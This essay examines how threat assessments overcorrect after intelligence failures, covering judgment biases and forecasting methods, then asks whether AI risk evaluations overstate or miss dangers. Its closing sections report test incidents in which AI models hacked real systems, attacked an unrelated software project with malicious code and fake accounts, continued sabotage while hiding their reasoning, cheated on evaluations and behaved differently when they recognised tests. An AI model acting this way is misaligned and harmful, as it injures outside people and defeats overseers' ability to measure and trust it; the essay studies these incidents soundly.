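
False alarms also occur without an earlier miss, as with the missile gap and the forecasts that followed the Rumsfeld Commission. In *Weapons grade*, Koch describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who sees the Iraq error as part of a decades-old habit of overestimating nuclear threats. If he is right, many of the false alarms that followed misses would have happened anyway.

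The evidence therefore suggests that overcorrection is a recurring risk, but does not show that it is the usual result. The risk seems greater when officials respond to a miss by changing their assumptions, as American analysts did with Iraq, and smaller when they collect new evidence or work out exactly where they went wrong.

A proper test would compare the accuracy of an agency's forecasts for several years before and after a public failure. Few agencies could supply the data. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track this accuracy, so they don't know which biases they have.

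## Why does imagining a threat make it seem likelier, and which methods help?

After a missed threat, officials often tell analysts to think of more ways things could go wrong. This can reveal a danger they had overlooked, but people also tend to give an event a higher probability after they have imagined it, explained it or broken it into parts, even if they have learned nothing new about it. The methods with the best evidence behind them are simple, such as making probabilities add up to 100 per cent and averaging several people's judgements. Some better-known methods have done little for accuracy, and nobody has tested whether others improve it.

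### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the other students did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained how an event might happen, and concluded that explaining it created causal links in their minds. Carroll argued that an event could seem likelier simply because it had become easier to imagine.

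The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and suggested a broader cause. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes how they see the problem, interpret evidence and look for more information. An analyst who supposes, for the sake of argument, that a truck is carrying chemical weapons will see the guard beside it as protecting something valuable. Some of the extra confidence remains after the exercise ends, and the analyst gives less weight to explanations that they never tried out in the same way.

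### Adding a cause

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

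An invasion and a break together cannot be likelier than a break alone, because every case of both is also a case of a break. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They also found it among 245 students, who gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1 per cent chance to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

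Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. The experiment also doesn't show which group's estimate was less accurate. The forecasters who judged the break alone may have forgotten about Poland and given too low a figure, in which case the scenario was a useful reminder. Either way, each detail added to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely to be true in full.

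Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading as the main way to judge how likely it was. Their second reason was that people overrate outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, relative to outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. An analyst who follows a terrorist plot step by step is therefore likely to overestimate its chances, because most of the things that could stop it are individually unlikely and dull to read about.

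### Splitting one threat into five

Amos Tversky and Koehler combined many of these findings in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that people can find for it. When someone compares a description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

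P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A general description, such as "an attack on the power grid", usually gets less support than its parts would get if somebody listed them. A list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws their attention to the ones they knew about.

Suppose a team gives an attack on the grid a support of 1 and no attack a support of 9. The judged probability of an attack is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Somebody then splits the attack into five routes: a bomb, a drone, a stolen password, a bribed employee and a sabotaged spare part. For simplicity, assume an attacker would use only one of them.

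The team now judges each route separately. Each is vivid enough to get a support of 0.5, so the five have 2.5 between them, although the attack as a whole had only 1. The alternative to the bomb is either no attack, with a support of 9, or an attack by some other route. Nobody is thinking much about the other routes at that moment, so suppose that they get only 0.5 between them. The judged probability of the bomb is then

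0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 5 per cent.

The same goes for the other four routes, and the total is 25 per cent. The team's estimate of the probability of an attack has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, although the team has learned nothing about any attacker.

Those support values are invented, but real experts have made errors at least as large. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged one of four possible outcomes, and the average answers were:

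- he dies in hospital: 14 per cent
- he leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26 per cent
- he lives for between one and ten years: 55 per cent
- he lives for more than ten years: 69 per cent.

Exactly one of these must happen, but the answers add up to 164 per cent. All four groups also gave higher figures than those in the medical literature.

The doctors might have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because they had told the doctors that others were judging different outcomes. When they gave 149 medical students the same case with only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or not, the average answers added up to 99 per cent. Tversky and Koehler ruled out the hint by asking 196 students what share of American married couples had a certain number of children, with each student taking that number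 from the last digit of their own telephone number. The average answers for the ten digits still added up to 199 per cent.

Evidence that fits every possibility makes the problem worse. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people one course that a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences. For all but seven people, the four probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which suit all four majors, than for physics and French literature, which suit none of them especially well. The same could happen to an investigator who has four bombing suspects and learns that the bomb was expertly made. If all four could have made it, the news should barely change how likely each is to be guilty, but it may make each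 of them look guiltier.

### What people leave off the list

Analysts should still make lists, because people can overlook possibilities that are left off. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that would not start. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability to the branch for "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

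Redelmeier and colleagues found the same neglect in 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them chose between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent. The other half saw a list that also named three more illnesses, and gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. One of the three was appendicitis, which every doctor knows can cause this kind of pain. The doctors with the longer list also gave gastroenteritis a probability of 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the other group.

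Neglect of this kind can affect what people do. In another case, 148 medical students considered a woman with a fever and a headache. Twenty per cent wanted a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32 per cent when it also mentioned several more serious illnesses.

Analysts will probably underrate a threat they leave off the list and overrate one they split into parts. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, which would help with threats too. In the power grid example, the team described five ways an attack could happen but left "no attack" as a single phrase. If it also listed reasons why nobody would attack or why an attempt would fail, the support for no attack might rise in the same proportion, from 9 to 22.5. Each route would then get 0.5/23.5, and the five would add up to about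 11 per cent, close to where the team began. American analysts did the opposite with Iraq when they thought of many ways it might be hiding weapons but wrote no paper on whether it had destroyed them.

### Tetlock's foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called those who relied on one big theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. The foxes forecast better and, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, were more willing to change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

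The foxes did worse when Tetlock asked experts to work through many scenarios for the future. Their probabilities for competing outcomes could add up to more than 100 per cent, which CXO Advisory, reviewing the book, calls the main danger of open-mindedness. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, especially foxes who specialised in the subject. They probably knew enough to think of a convincing route to almost any outcome. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same habit in judgements about the past, where experts with strong theories tended to reject the idea that history could easily have gone differently.

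Totals above 100 per cent are certainly wrong. The finding that scenarios made forecasts less accurate is weaker evidence, because most dramatic scenarios never happen, so any exercise that raises their estimated probabilities will usually look bad afterwards. One of Tetlock's exercises concerned the future of Canada. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had become more worried about a break-up was not obviously being foolish.

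The result is still a problem for an agency that has just missed a threat, because it will probably want the wider search to be led by open-minded specialists, the people whose estimates the search is most likely to inflate. They may be the best people to write the scenarios, but somebody else should check their probabilities.

### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the error over Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is then the most likely.

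Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not count evidence in favour of an explanation, which can give strange results. Suppose that four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. ACH would rank a rival explanation first even if it had almost no support, as long as the fifth piece contradicted it only mildly.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report on an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to estimate how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The right answer was 46 per cent for the Conda tribe and 31, 15 and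 8 per cent for the others. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. The rest could use any method they liked.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
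| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group used the population shares less and drew less consistent conclusions, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The other differences in the table were small enough to be due to chance. Neither group did well, since guessing would have produced the right tribe a quarter of the time. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this did not improve their probability estimates.

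A defender of ACH could fairly object that the test used beginners. The analysts had about 14 months' experience on average, and only five of the 25 who used ACH followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. The problem was also artificial, although Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should work better on messier ones. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence of doubtful reliability, and again ACH did not make their probabilities more consistent.

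The more important limit is that the analysts were given all four possible answers, so the experiment did not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed. That might have been ACH's main benefit in 2002, because a grid with a column for "Iraq destroyed its weapons" would at least have made analysts consider the idea.

### Methods that produce more ideas

Most of the evidence for the other popular methods concerns the number or originality of people's ideas, or how confident they feel. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which a devil's advocate was assigned to argue against the majority with groups in which a member really disagreed. The real dissenters led people to more original ideas. This is a reason to look for sincere dissenters, but it doesn't show that the groups reached truer conclusions. Team B consisted of sincere dissenters with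 plenty of ideas, and most of its estimates were wrong.

In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, members of a team suppose that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people give more reasons for an event if they treat it as certain. They did not test whether the reasons were correct, though supporters of premortems often cite the experiment as proof that the method makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome. Klein and two colleagues later found that premortems lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. That is helpful if the people were overconfident, as planners often are.

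In a premortem, people treat a disaster as though it had happened, and Koehler's review found that this sort of task makes an event seem more likely. A team could sensibly use a premortem to find weaknesses in its defences, but should not estimate the chance of an attack straight afterwards.

George Tenet set up the CIA's Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write deliberately unconventional papers. In a February 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, the Red Cell asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. There is no public record of how often the Red Cell's ideas have proved right. Accuracy alone would not be a fair test, because a paper on an unlikely possibility is useful if it leads somebody to check, though a busy reader may mistake it for a forecast.

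One way to avoid this problem is to use scenarios without asking for probabilities. Dhami, Belton, Önkal and Aven (2025) propose adapting scenario planning so that people come to expect surprises. That might prepare an organisation for a wider range of threats, but the organisation would still need probabilities to decide which threats to spend money on.

### Asking differently and combining the answers

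Small changes to a question can prevent some of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31 per cent made this mistake. When the question asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, 25 per cent made it. An analyst might ask how many of 100 countries in Iraq's position would be hiding weapons, and how many of those would be using mobile factories.

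Training has a modest effect. American intelligence agencies sponsored a four-year forecasting tournament. Collins's *Better forecasting* reports that some participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probability or scenarios. The scenario course also told them to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Welton Chang and his colleagues found that training improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11 per cent. This is better evidence than a laboratory puzzle provides, because the forecasts were about real events.

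An organisation can also adjust analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they add up to 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues used the nearest set of probabilities that did so, which usually means subtracting the same amount from each figure when the total is too high. This cut the average error in the tribes experiment from 23 to 15 percentage points. Some of that improvement came from arithmetic alone, since the same adjustment reduced the error of random numbers from 33 to 21 points.

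The correction works only if the list covers every possibility, including the harmless ones. In the power grid example, the five routes had 5 per cent each and "no attack" had 90 per cent, which makes 115 per cent. Subtracting 2.5 points from each figure leaves a 12.5 per cent chance of an attack, while shrinking every figure in proportion leaves 25/115, or almost 22 per cent. Both methods produce figures that add up to 100 per cent, so the team still has to decide whether it trusts its first judgement of the whole more than its later judgements of the parts.

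Mandel and colleagues then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error further, to 9 points, 61 per cent below where it started. Much of this improvement again came from random errors cancelling out, and averaging just two or three people gave most of the benefit. But larger groups did get better at putting the tribes in the right order, which never happened with random numbers. The figures come from a single puzzle with a known answer, so the gain in real intelligence work could be smaller.

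Averaging estimates cannot remove an error that every analyst shares. If 50 analysts read the same five scenarios and each raises their estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 25 per cent, the average will also rise to 25 per cent. A manager could guard against this by having some analysts estimate the chance before they see the scenarios, and by asking anyone who later gives a higher figure what new evidence justifies it.

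## Do AI assessments now miss dangers or overstate them?

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It added them because its staff could not yet show that the model was safely below a danger level they had set in advance, although they had not found it to be dangerous. This put the burden of proof on safety, much as American analysts had done with Iraq's weapons. Critics accuse AI developers both of exaggerating dangers and of overlooking them. The record differs between biology, hacking, deception and AI research, partly because a model capable of harm may never attempt it, or may try and fail.

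### The "cannot rule out" standard

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons such as biological or chemical ones. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, stronger safeguards applied to any model that reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had shown that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but it had not shown this for Opus 4. It said it might relax the safeguards on Opus 4 if further testing did.

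The new safeguards were fairly narrow. Extra AI systems called classifiers read users' messages and the model's answers, and blocked material that could help someone through a long weapons project. Anthropic also made the model harder to steal. It admitted the classifiers would occasionally block legitimate questions.

OpenAI made a similar decision about its new product, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025. It defined "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the product as High and turned on the matching safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 that August and explained the decision in almost the same words.

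The choice of presumption matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two developers each regard something as shown only when they are 95 per cent sure of it. The first presumes safety, so it adds safeguards only when the chance that a model is over the threshold exceeds 95 per cent. The second presumes danger and adds them whenever that chance exceeds 5 per cent. If both see the same test results and put the chance at 30 per cent, only the second adds safeguards.

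Presuming danger is therefore a way of setting a low decision threshold, which can be the right thing to do. Suppose that a model over the capability threshold would add $2 billion a year to the expected losses from attacks, and that safeguards costing $50 million a year would avert half of that. By the rule given earlier, the developer should add them at any probability above

$50 million / (0.5 × $2 billion) = 5 per cent.

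These figures are invented. Someone who put the added losses at $100 million would never add the safeguards.

The presumption works better here than it did with Iraq, because Anthropic can test its own model as often as it likes. Removing a classifier is also much easier than undoing an invasion. But the presumption can become permanent. Once models do as well as experts on written tests, no written test can show that they are safe, and a developer needs slow, expensive laboratory trials to find out whether the danger is real.

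### A precaution is not a finding

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that its new Claude model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out". The OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu likewise said that OpenAI had activated its safeguards without definitive evidence, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), leaves out this uncertainty, although the article says only that the model "might" raise the risk.

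The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, praised OpenAI's decision and, in *Risky Business*, called this sort of precaution essential for new technologies. One can agree and still think ChatGPT Agent was probably harmless. Threat inflation begins when someone cites the safeguards as evidence of danger, because the developer would have added them whether or not the system was dangerous.

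### The rules in 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. Under version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, it publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In a report covering Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Unlike a threshold, this kind of judgment allows for degrees of danger, but the wording is too vague to score.

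OpenAI has kept its named thresholds and extended the precautionary approach to hacking. In February 2026 it classified a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A month later, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one.

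Governments have begun to turn these promises into obligations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a European Union code of practice among the rules for leading developers. California makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company that sets them high could therefore obey the law and still miss a danger.

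### The GPT-2 warning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text, and famously warned that people could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Because of this fear, it at first published only a version about one-twelfth of the full size. Some researchers dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and when it released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

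The warning was a poor forecast. Two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model in August, so people had more than two months to misuse it before OpenAI's release, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. The precaution is easier to defend, because OpenAI had said in February that it was not sure it was making the right decision, and delaying a research model by nine months was a small sacrifice.

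Later models did make convincing machine-written text cheap and common, so OpenAI was partly right about where the technology was going. But that doesn't show that its warning about GPT-2 was correct. If a warning about one model counts as correct whenever some later model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can ever show that it was a false alarm.

### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

Much of the concern about biology comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. That year the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most of the experts it surveyed had not expected AI to match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030, but the institute found that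 o3 already had.

A high score shows what a model knows, but developers' thresholds concern uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance compared with other available tools. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial in which some people get the AI and others have only the internet.

Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic ran a small trial in which groups of roughly ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People using Opus 4 with its safeguards off averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times the 25 per cent averaged by people using only the internet. The result helps to explain why Anthropic could not clear the model, but someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

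*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a broader study of work done on a computer, with and without large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. On some tests the AI did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of it.

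Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half the participants could use the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers off. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

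| | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan (2025) | Roughly 10 per group | Scores about 2.5 times as high |
| Questions and coding (2026) | 57 | About 4 times as accurate |
| Laboratory work (2026) | 153 | About 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The figure of 1.4 in the table comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues built afterwards to combine all the tasks. The people with AI got further through the procedures and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any AI model had.

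Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI would finish, and 12 per cent of those without. That would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. They clearly underestimated how hard the work was for beginners. It is less clear whether they overestimated the effect of AI. They expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the plausible range for the core tasks just includes that figure. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

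Experts were too slow to see that AI would do well on a virology test, and forecasters then overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

Even a real uplift does not tell us how many attacks to expect. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice causes a biological disaster costing $1 trillion. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, it adds an expected loss of

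0.4 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $40 million a year.

An uplift of 2.6 times adds $160 million. The number of people who want to attempt such a thing matters as much as the uplift, and no laboratory trial measures that number. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and equipment.

Anthropic and OpenAI were right to take precautions in 2025, since nobody had yet run a large laboratory trial. Anyone who took their decisions to mean that a chatbot could guide a beginner through the work was overstating the danger. Using the trial by Hong and colleagues to dismiss the danger now would be a worse mistake. The models it tested were already over a year old by the autumn of 2026, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

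### Hacking, with and without permission

AI's ability to hack is easier to measure, because a model does the work itself and a computer can check whether it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models practice challenges of increasing length. In 2026 it reported that the length of the challenges models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had beaten its earlier trends. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind.

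By that summer, Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic, which later examined four such incidents, says the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet.

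UK AISI then disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos 5, while trying to solve a hacking challenge, attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had run the challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of the 10 to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, leaving 1 in the other models' 79 runs. The attempts failed and, according to a passage of AISI's technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), caused no known harm.

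The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the models not to deceive people, a small failure of imagination for an organisation that specialises in dangerous AI behaviour. It explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is supposed to make them behave as intended, needed such an instruction.

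Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack offline and added facts to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

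Some of the model's reasoning resembles the mistakes over Iraq. The software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues found many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly bad ones that the maintainer was real. They think the model favoured conclusions that let it continue its task.

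They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Reason for caution about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Considered that this might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Wrote that the results it saw were fabricated in 89% of runs |
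| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often ran out of working memory |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Wrote that the results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Mostly gave practical obstacles, not harm, as its reason for stopping |

The last row shows why a low score can mislead. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, a more capable model with the same tendencies might not hold back at all. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often, though they were also more likely to classify the situation as fake.

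The warnings about hacking have held up better than those about biology. OpenAI began treating its models as potentially capable of dangerous hacking in February 2026, and within six months several companies' models had gone after real targets during tests. If anything, evaluators underestimated how readily some models would attack strangers. But AISI's incident caused no known harm, and the models in these tests lacked safeguards that ordinary users cannot switch off. Mythos 5's 60 per cent is therefore not the chance that it will attack somebody in everyday use.

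### The charge of inflation

Some of the most careful criticism of AI warnings has come from AISI itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues examined research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought a chimpanzee named Nim was making sentences, until he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

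Summerfield and his colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming was. They described results with words such as "deceive" and "want", which suggest a human mind. Many already believed that AI was dangerous. A model that follows a strongly worded instruction to reach a goal no matter what may produce an alarming transcript without having any goal of its own.

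This criticism applies only partly to AISI's investigation of Mythos 5. The researchers varied one thing at a time, compared several models and counted results instead of picking out memorable ones. They still relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour, and they described that reasoning as "motivated". They found Mythos 5 using unacceptable means to finish a task it had been given, which falls short of scheming because there is no sign that it had a secret plan of its own.

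Direct tests for sabotage have given less alarming results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. A later and more worrying test by UK AISI gave models a work history in which they appeared to have already begun sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it presented to the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models. This is evidence of deception in a situation AISI constructed, and AISI does not know what causes it. The warnings about scheming went further than the evidence supported in 2025, and they still do, although the evidence is now stronger.

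In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools. They also argue that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. A model that passes a bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, which involves much more than answering exam questions.

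They also think that safety researchers are wrong to look for protection in the model itself. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so the best defences come after the email is written, such as email filters and more secure computers. They would rather make society resilient than take drastic action against dangers that nobody can estimate.

The laboratory trial in biology supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since excellent test scores turned into little practical help. The hacking incidents fit their argument less well, because slow adoption protects people only when harm depends on somebody learning to use a tool, and Mythos 5 attacked a stranger without anyone having to adopt anything. They could reasonably reply that the attack failed and that ordinary security measures exist to stop such attacks, but that reply holds only as long as the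 attacks keep failing.

Critics also say that companies profit from alarm. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than large firms. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused some large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to an article about Anthropic's hacking disclosures under the headline "Real worry or marketing?"

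The motive is plausible, but it does not explain the pattern well. Most of the evidence about Mythos 5 comes from a government institute that has nothing to sell. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, helped pay for the laboratory trial that found little uplift. Companies can also profit from saying nothing about a danger. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticises OpenAI for not mentioning misalignment when it launched the product, and for apparently not measuring the product's autonomy, the ability OpenAI seemed to consider most relevant. If that is right, OpenAI was highly cautious about biology but may have missed another danger in the same launch.

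A company's warning is more believable when the company gives something up to act on it. Classifiers that block paying customers are better evidence of sincere concern than a press release. But sincere concern can still be wrong, as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 show.

### How tests go wrong

People who think that assessments understate the danger usually start with elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A tester who gives a model too little time or computing power will record a failure where a determined attacker would succeed. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the technology seemed to be advancing. The novices in the laboratory trial may also have failed to get the AI's full ability, because 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it.

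Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an ability it does not have.

A model that recognises a test is harder to assess. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in real life, and the test will overstate the danger. If it suspects that somebody is checking on it, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

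The effect can be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.4 × 10 per cent = 4 per cent.

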